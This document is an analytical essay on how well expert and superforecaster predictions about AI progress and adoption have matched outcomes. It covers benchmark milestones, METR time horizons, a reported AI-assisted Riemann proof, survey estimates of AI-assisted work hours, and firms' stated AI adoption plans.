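| Milestone and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

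He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and moderate confidence that combining the two questions is right. He recommends against quoting a single date, and prefers to report the dates by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%, along with the spread of opinion. In his analysis, a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

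The argument for combining the questions is that people will quote one number anyway, and separate results let them choose the one they like. But if respondents really understood tasks and occupations differently, the combined date of 2073 may not answer either question. Adamczewski acknowledges that, with wording effects this large, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. He replies that Grace and colleagues already combine answers given as dates with answers given as probabilities, so anyone who refuses on principle to mix wordings would have to separate those too.

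## How expert technology forecasts compared with what happened

Rewording a question can move an expert forecast by decades, and only outcomes can show which wording gets the most accurate answers. Several expert forecasts about technology are now old enough to check. Some concern capability, such as whether an AI system can win a game, and others concern deployment, such as how many taxi rides have no driver. Experts could be good at forecasting one and bad at forecasting the other, so the two kinds of forecast need separate scores.

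### The milestones of 2016

By January 2022, AI had met two of the milestones that ESPAI's first respondents considered in 2016. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top poker players in July 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari video games in March 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2016 respondents had given a 50% chance of the poker milestone by mid-2021 and of the Atari milestone by late 2033.

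The forecast gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, but it arrived more than 13 years earlier, in 2020. If the chance is the same every year, 50% over 17.5 years implies about 14% over the first 3.8 years, so the early arrival was surprising but not extraordinary. The same calculation gives about 35% for poker arriving by the time it did. The poker forecast may not have been late at all, since Scott Alexander's table of median answers puts that milestone in 2019.

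The error made by researchers who answered in autumn 2019 is harder to excuse. They predicted that the Atari milestone would be reached in 2024, but DeepMind announced it only five to six months after they answered.

Forecast errors also become visible sooner when a milestone arrives early. By January 2022, a milestone forecast for 2033 could have been met early, but it could not yet be late. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the number of milestones that respondents expected by that month with the number AI had met. The expected number is the sum of the probabilities, so a group that gives ten milestones a 40% chance each expects four. The 2016 respondents expected 3.92 and AI had met two, which is within the 95% range of one to seven. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65 and AI had met one. On this test, experts were if anything slightly too optimistic. AI had not met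 the milestone that both groups expected soonest, beating the best human players at Angry Birds, although the 2016 respondents' forecast date for it was mid-2020.

The count of two could be too low or too high. Zhang and colleagues could count only public achievements, and they suspect that some other milestones were already feasible, which was enough to meet the 2016 question's definition. But ESPAI's 2023 survey still listed beating professional players at all Atari games as a future event, which most respondents expected within ten years (Time, 2024). Under that stricter definition, the count falls to one.

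A cutoff date can also make a good forecast look bad. If an expert gives a milestone a 70% chance of happening by 1 January and it happens on 8 January, a yes-or-no score counts the forecast as a failure. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for every date, not only the deadline.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions in 2022 about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions to be settled, which cover AI, energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

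| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. On average, experts had given 24.6% to what happened and superforecasters 9.7%.

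Across all 38 questions, though, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On AI benchmarks, however, assuming no change would have been very inaccurate. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat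 the trend rule.

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative asked 86 teams of social scientists to predict monthly changes in 12 measures of American society, such as political polarization and life satisfaction, for a year from May 2020. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models or members of the public. In a second round, with newer data, they beat all three statistical models on five of the 12 measures, up from one in the first round.

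Accuracy on the tournament's settled questions is also little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run scores and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

### What one surprising result can show

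If superforecasters' probabilities are reliable, about one in 43 of the events they give a 2.3% chance should happen. The Olympiad result could have been one of those events, but it can still be a good reason to trust the forecasters less.

How much less depends on the alternative. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the forecasters are reliable, and otherwise believes that events they put at 2.3% really happen 25% of the time. The result was about 11 times more likely under the second view. After seeing it, the reader should be only 27% sure that the forecasters are reliable:

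(0.8 × 0.023) / (0.8 × 0.023 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.27

An event with a stated probability of 40% would have taught the reader much less, because it was never very surprising.

This calculation is fair only if the reader chose the question before knowing the answer. With 38 independent questions, each about an event with a 2.3% chance, at least one of the events would occur 59% of the time, so anyone who searches a long list of forecasts for the worst miss will probably find a bad one.

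The other three AI questions make chance a less convincing explanation. The four results weren't independent, because better language models help with all of them, so the probability of all four occurring lies between two extremes. If they were independent, it would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they always occurred together, it would equal the probability of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. In both cases, the experts' forecasts fit the results better.

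### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by late summer 2025, when LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and a quarter said at least 50%.

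The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are roughly what would follow if mathematicians kept to their old pace and AI helped with whatever they solved. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which implies about a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040.

The event came much sooner. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven problems. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that two independent groups of specialists confirmed it within a day. Spreading the median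 expert's 10% evenly over the time to the end of 2027 gives roughly a 5% chance by 20 November 2026.

Most experts had no special knowledge of number theory, but specialists were surprised too. Six weeks earlier, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that in his lifetime and found the full proof far more shocking.

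Some of LEAP's more optimistic experts were right for reasons that had little to do with the proof. Many of them cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. The model that then helped to prove a different conjecture came from another company. The pessimists often argued that AI could recombine known techniques but not produce the new ideas such a problem needs. Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof takes a completely different approach from the October result, which had used many familiar ideas.

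The proof may not settle LEAP's question in time. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the Clay institute considers a prize only after an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Several panellists gave low figures for 2027 and 2030 because of this delay. They were partly forecasting the institute's procedures, so the proof doesn't show that they underestimated AI.

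AI's contribution easily qualifies as substantial assistance. Alpöge steered the search at first, but he acknowledges that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. The same proof would not satisfy a stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035, which could still turn out to be right.

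### Forecasts that fell behind within weeks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the research organization measures AI capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model itself is often several times faster.

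In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the record would have had to double about every seven months. Instead, it doubled in 18 days. From there, even one doubling a year would have taken it past 3.4 hours before the end of June. The forecast was almost certainly too low, and METR's next updates gave no sign of a slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities in November as rising fast and getting harder to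 measure.

The panel's longer-range answers imply that experts expected progress to slow. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. But a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours by about September 2027 if it kept doubling every seven months. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is closer to the trend.

The measurements are less exact than the figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes makes them look. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 if it were as large as the typical difference between people. With an error of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in all his variations, so the trend is more reliable than any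 single measurement. METR warns that its task set gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

The same proportional increase in task length may not always require the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling that LEAP's experts failed to foresee was in the harder range, above 30 minutes.

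Another LEAP forecast failed almost as quickly. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. One fewer correct answer would have made GPT-5.2's score 27%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but with so few problems the result is weaker evidence that AI was years ahead of their forecast.

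Scores like these are also weaker evidence about ordinary work than about benchmarks. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most real jobs, with all the necessary information supplied and a clear test of success. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The METR result from May implies 80% success on tasks of about the same length, with an older model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's in more than messiness, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But an expert who gave a low forecast because real work is messy might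 have been right about that work, even if the forecast was too low for the benchmark.

### Forecasts of deployment

The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in energy. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

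Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters in both fields. That made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. This may help explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall. The experts' better results on AI could reflect greater knowledge of the subject or a general tendency to expect more progress.

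Energy experts have erred in the opposite direction on wind power. Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 wind specialists in 2015, and the median forecasts were for costs to fall by roughly 25% to 30% by 2030. When they repeated the survey five years later, costs had already fallen much faster than the first group had predicted, and the new forecasts of costs in 2050 were about half the old ones. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared past forecasts for several energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They found that both expert surveys and statistical models had mostly underestimated progress, though the models had come closer.

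Price alone doesn't determine how much a technology is used. Cheap wind turbines still need sites, permits and power lines, and governments may subsidize expensive hydrogen. Of these examples, only the carbon-capture forecast was directly about deployment.

The best-known failed forecasts about self-driving cars come from people selling the cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have robotaxis operating the following year. Tesla started a small service in Texas in June 2025, with an employee in each car. One of LEAP's experts cited Musk's record on self-driving cars as a reason to discount the predictions of AI company leaders. But Musk had customers and investors to impress, so his record is weak evidence of how independent experts would have answered a survey.

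LEAP has now put such a question to independent experts, and Murphy and colleagues report a pooled median forecast of about 7% of American ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles in 2027 and 19% in 2030. The 2030 forecast is wide, with the middle half of the distribution running from 7% to 46%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster explains why he expects less than 7% in 2027. He compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. The cars may eventually be able to drive almost anywhere, but companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

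Radiology has no comparable survey, but it was the subject of a famous forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton's claim about capability is debatable, since AI can match specialists on only some kinds of scan. His advice about training also assumed that hospitals would quickly replace doctors once the software was good enough. But radiologists do more than read images, and hospitals, insurers and regulators all help decide what software may do without them.

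Much longer records exist for Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Japan's government has run large Delphi studies since 1971. Its later reviews found that roughly two-thirds of the developments in the early studies had come about at least partly after about 20 years. That is better than the reputation of long-range forecasting suggests, but a large share of these successes were only partial. A development could also count as a success if it arrived years after the experts' date, so the figure doesn't show whether their forecasts were too early or too late. The second round of a Delphi study also doesn't protect against errors that the experts share.

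### Too late on capability, too early on deployment?

The evidence that experts expected AI capability too late is fairly strong for forecasts made since 2022. The benchmark questions all had fixed dates, so early arrivals can't have distorted the sample as they could have with the 2016 milestones. The misses on mathematics, programming and long tasks were all in the same direction. However, these forecasts all come from one period of unusually rapid progress. If experts failed to anticipate how well large language models would work, all these forecasts would be too low for the same reason and should count as little more than one mistake. The 2016 survey covered a different period, and its respondents were too late on Atari, too early on Angry Birds, and expected slightly more milestones than AI achieved.

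Far fewer forecasts of deployment have been scored. Hydrogen and carbon capture fell short of experts' expectations, while wind power got cheaper faster than they expected. Even three errors in the same direction would be weak evidence of bias, because that would happen by chance a quarter of the time if experts were equally likely to be early or late. Musk's and Hinton's predictions were too early, but people remember them because they were bold and wrong, while nobody keeps a list of cautious remarks about technologies that then spread quickly.

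Experts also know that deployment takes longer than capability alone would suggest. LEAP's panellists often mention regulation, cost and institutional habits when they explain their forecasts, and they may overestimate these obstacles. A proper test would compare the same experts' forecasts of capability and deployment, made at the same time for the same technology. For self-driving cars, that would mean asking when a car could drive safely in any American city without human help, and what share of trips such cars would provide.

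## Reading a survey about AI use at work

LEAP's forecast for generative AI at work is easier to check before its date arrives than most forecasts of AI deployment, because economists publish a new measurement every quarter. In 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

### What the 18% refers to

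A prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, reproduces LEAP's question. Panellists forecast what percentage of US work hours "will be estimated as assisted by generative AI" in 2025, 2027 and 2030. The answer will come from a future round of a study linked to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or from a similar study that a panel of experts selects, so the panellists were forecasting a survey result. The median expert said 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

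In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask employed Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they used generative AI for their job last week. Workers who used it then report on how many workdays they did so (one, more than one, or every workday) and how long they spent on it a day (less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours). Someone with a 40-hour, five-day week who chooses "more than one" workday and "1 to 4 hours" could have used AI for between 2 hours (two days of one hour) and 16 hours (four days of four hours). To produce the figure, Bick and colleagues add up the low estimates and the high estimates across all workers and report the midpoint.

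The two totals for late 2024 are far apart, at 1.6% and 6.6% of all work hours, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the midpoint at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. That rise of 2.2 points is less than half the width of the 2024 range, so the level of use is much less certain than the direction of change. Figures for small groups also vary sharply between quarters. Among scientists, the share of hours rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% two quarters later, then fell to 10.1%.

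Murphy and colleagues found that the middle half of the experts' estimates for 2030 ran from about 9% to 30%, and that the typical expert's own range was almost as wide.

### Checking the forecast step by step

Employers and workers will decide how much they use AI, and the panel's experts have almost no say in it.

The share of hours can rise because more people use AI or because each user relies on it for longer. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% had. If users work average hours, dividing the share of hours by the share of workers shows how much of a typical user's week involves AI:

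late 2024: 4.1 / 28.2 ≈ 14.5%

mid-2026: 6.3 / 39.2 ≈ 16.1%

Most of the growth so far has come from new users. But even if every American worker used AI every week, as much as users did in mid-2026, it would assist with only 16% of work hours. To reach 18%, people must use it for more of their working day. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes AI use at work as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use it in more than 80% of occupations, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it.

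The outcome was more than five years away when the experts answered, and it is still four years away. The table shows three ways to extend the recent trend to the last quarter of 2030.

| Assumption from mid-2026 onwards | Hours assisted in late 2030 |
|---|---|
| The share of hours rises by the same 1.3 points a year | 12% |
| The share of workers rises by the same 6.3 points a year, and hours per user grow by 5.9% a year | 14% |
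| The share of hours grows by the same 28% a year | 19% |

The third line comes closest to the median expert forecast, but if the number of users and the hours per user both keep growing at their recent rates, it implies that about 91% of workers will use AI every week. Growth in the number of users will probably slow well before that. All three lines also depend on just two measurements, each with sampling error.

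Missing answers matter less here than in the conference surveys. If the number of experts who answered the work-hours question was the same as the number who took part in LEAP's second wave, 62 of the 339 didn't answer it. Even if all 62 would have given lower figures than everyone who answered, or all 62 higher figures, the full panel's median would lie between the 39th and 61st percentiles of the answers given, or roughly 14% to 23%. This range doesn't account for experts who never joined the panel.

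The baseline is a bigger problem. Panellists saw a current level of 2%, from an early version of the paper by Bick and colleagues. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. This revision raised the estimate about as much as changes in workers' behavior did over the next seven quarters.

The effect of the wrong baseline on the forecast depends on how the experts reasoned. Given the right baseline, someone who estimated the level directly, perhaps by picturing how many people would use AI and for how long, would still say 18%. Someone who expected a rise of 16 points from the current level would say 20%, and someone who expected use to grow ninefold would say 37%. LEAP could have found out which kind of reasoning was most common by showing each baseline to a random half of the panel.

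The baseline was too low, but the experts also seem to have overestimated growth. To go from 2% in late 2024 to 18% in late 2030, the share would have to grow by a little over 40% a year, while the measured share has grown by about 28% a year. The two errors have roughly canceled out so far, and the median forecast of 8% for 2027 looks reasonable. The forecast of 4% for 2025 was too low by the revised measure, which had already reached 4.1% in late 2024.

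LEAP doesn't appear to have repeated the question, so nobody knows whether the experts would still say 18% after seeing the corrected baseline and the newer data. A second round would show whether they had tied their answers to the 2% figure, since those who had would now have to raise them.

### A range to take away

A sensible range for the figure that Bick and colleagues publish for 2030 is roughly 8% to 35%, with a middle value near 15%. The range is a judgement, meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the published figure.

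The result would be at the bottom of the range if half of all workers used AI every week but relied on it no more than today's users do. The top would require roughly seven in eight workers to use it for 40% of their hours. The range is wider than the typical expert's 9% to 28% because experts meant that interval to contain the answer only half the time, and because the interval doesn't allow for errors the experts share. The middle is a little below 18% because two of the three trend lines are too, and because the easiest source of growth, new users, will eventually run out.

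Better AI could raise the figure quickly, and experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. But the survey counts only the time people spend actively using AI. If an AI agent works for three hours on a task that took its user five minutes to describe, the user might report five minutes. AI could therefore do much more of the work with little increase in the measured share of hours.

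### What firms say they will do

Firms decide for themselves whether to use AI, so their answers about their plans resemble voters' answers about how they will vote. The US Census Bureau collects such answers every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the survey covers 1.2 million businesses, divided into groups of 200,000. Each firm gets four or five questionnaires over a year, 12 weeks apart. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms answered each round, roughly one in ten of those asked.

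The Census Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the past two weeks, and whether it expected to do so during the next six months. In November 2025 the Bureau widened both questions to cover AI "in any of its business functions". The table compares firms' expectations with what they later reported.

| When firms answered | Expected use in six months | Later use |
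|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Share using AI up by more than a quarter | Up by 14% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% of firms | In line with expectations by the end of June |
| September 2025 | About 14% | No comparable figure, because the wording changed |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About 21% | Just over 21% |

The figures in the first row and the later use in the last row come from the trade publication TechInformed. The expectations in the last two rows come from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Two other sources agree with the last row. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected use to reach 22% within six months. WeWork's analysis of the Census data, reported in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*,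 put actual use at 21.7% in July.

This is far more accurate than yes-or-no answers have to be. If 21% of firms say yes, Manski's bounds allow the share that goes on to use AI to be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The survey was probably this accurate mainly because most of the firms expecting to use AI were already using it. About 18% of firms were users at the end of 2025, so if none of them planned to stop, they made up six in seven of the firms that said yes. The survey is therefore better judged by whether it can predict the remaining 3 percentage points.

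Highfill and Samuels' *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares firms' expected and actual AI use between 2023 and 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently about as fast as expected. On average, expectations came within 2 percentage points of later use, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

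An error of 2 points is about what a forecast of no change would have produced, because the share of firms using AI rose by only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about 2 points every six months. The economist Nathan Goldschlag offers better evidence that firms' plans help predict their later use of AI. In August 2024 the share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise faster, and growth in current use sped up about six months later. A forecast based only on past use would have missed that change, although one correct turning point is limited evidence that plans are a reliable guide.

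Expectations are less reliable for single sectors. At the end of 2025, firms in finance and in professional services underestimated how much their use would grow by the second quarter of 2026. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of sector figures at 1 to 3 points, so some of these misses may be due to chance. The latest expectations are for modest growth. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 14% of retailers used AI in early May 2026 and about 17% expected to within six months. In the information sector, which includes publishing and software, the figures were 40% and 42%.

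The published comparisons use totals, so they show only net change. Some firms that planned to start using AI may not have done so, while others started without planning to. The Census Bureau could measure both groups by comparing each firm's answers two rounds apart, because that gap is 24 weeks, close to the six months in the question. It could also ask for a percent chance, as on the Juster scale, to learn how many firms are unsure.

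About 10% to 11% of respondents in late 2025 answered "do not know" to the question about AI use. If all their firms used AI, the rate of AI use would be nearly 29% instead of 18%. Allen thinks most people who don't know enough to answer correctly choose this option, so these answers probably reflect ignorance of what colleagues are doing more than indecision.

### Why estimates of AI use differ so much

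Changing the survey's wording in November 2025 raised reported AI use by more than firms had expected it to rise in six months. Goldschlag reports that 10% of firms said they used AI in September and 17.3% said so in early November. Firms had expected a rise of about 4 points.

Survey results depend even more on what researchers count. The table gives American estimates from late 2025, except for the last row, which is from the second quarter of 2026.

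| What researchers count | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workforce at firms whose executives report using AI | 78% |
| Work hours with help from generative AI | 6.3% |

All of these can be roughly right at once. Allen notes that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. Large firms are the most likely to use AI, so the reported share of users rises when a survey gives larger firms more weight. An executive can truthfully report that a firm uses AI when only a few departments do. People also differ in what they count as AI, and executives may feel pressure to report using it.

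Firms' plans therefore help little with LEAP's question. If another 4% of firms start using AI and most of them are small, the share of work hours will barely rise. It would rise much more if large firms that already use AI gave it to all their staff, but those firms' answers to the Census Bureau's yes-or-no question would not change.

### What executives and employees expect

Between November 2025 and January 2026, economists at several central banks and universities asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the use of AI and its effects (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, *Firm Data on AI*, 2026). They found that 69% of firms used AI, and that 75% of executives expected their firms to use it within three years.

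About nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They predicted that over the next three years, AI would on average raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. That reduction would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028.

The averages don't show how few firms expected a change. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, reports that 60% of firms expected AI to have no effect on their productivity in the next three years. If the other 40% account for the whole predicted gain, they expected about 3.5% on average. Across all firms, executives reported an average effect of 0.29% for the past three years, and the average they predicted for the next three was almost five times as large.

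Yotzov and colleagues also put the questions to about 3,000 American employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The researchers compare this with the executives' average for all four countries, but a comparison with American executives alone is fairer.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Executives, four countries | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|---|
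| Productivity | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Employment | −0.7% | −1.2% | +0.5% |

The gap on employment is then 1.7 points, not 1.2. Executives deserve more weight on this question because they decide how many people to hire, so their answer is partly a plan. Employees are mostly guessing what their managers will do, and they may prefer not to think about losing their jobs. The case for giving executives more weight is weaker on productivity. They can decide to buy AI tools but not how much the tools will help, and employees who use the tools every day may have a better idea than executives, who use them for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

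Earlier adopters' goals were a poor guide to results. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms that used AI between 2016 and 2018 gave for adopting it with what happened in their industries. In industries where more firms had wanted to automate labor, labor's contribution to growth did not fall significantly compared with other industries. The data were too coarse to show whether individual firms had met their goals, and AI was far less capable then. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with executives' forecasts of job cuts.

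Later answers from executives suggest that AI will spread to few new firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports on a survey wave from May to July 2026, which added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. The gap between current and expected use was 6 points in the earlier wave, but the two waves covered different countries, so the difference doesn't establish that plans have changed. Firms in most countries expected to use less generative AI in three years. Probably few of them plan to give up tools they have only just adopted, so some executives may have misunderstood the question.

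### When plans deserve more weight than forecasts

*When do purchase intentions predict sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 2007) compared cases in which researchers had recorded people's intentions to buy a product and then tracked purchases. Intentions and purchases were more closely related for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, and over short horizons than over long ones. The relationship was also stronger when people were asked about a specific brand or model instead of a whole category, and when they compared several products instead of judging one alone. Intentions were better at predicting whether people would try a product than at predicting total sales.

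The Census Bureau's question meets several of these conditions. It asks about only the next six months, AI tools are already on sale, and it asks whether a firm will use AI at all, which is closer to trying a product than to total sales. But AI is a very broad category, and firms may disagree about what belongs in it. Still, in estimating the share of American firms that will use AI next spring, the firms' own plans should get more weight than the forecasts of a panel of AI experts, who would mostly be guessing at what the firms already know.

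Firms' survey answers are a weaker guide to work hours in 2030. This outcome resembles total sales, it is four years off, and many of the tools people will use then don't exist yet. A firm can't make definite plans for a product it has never seen. AI experts have at least some idea of what such products might do, so their forecasts deserve more weight here, even though their record on deployment is short and mixed. Executives' three-year forecasts fall between these cases and are most useful for decisions the executives control, such as hiring in the coming year.

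Better questions would make adopters' plans more useful for longer horizons. A researcher could ask a firm which AI products it has budgeted for, how many employees will get them and how many hours a week it expects each person to use them. Multiplying the last two figures and adding up the results across firms would give a forecast in the same units as LEAP's. Researchers could test the new forecast within a year against Bick and colleagues' quarterly measurements.
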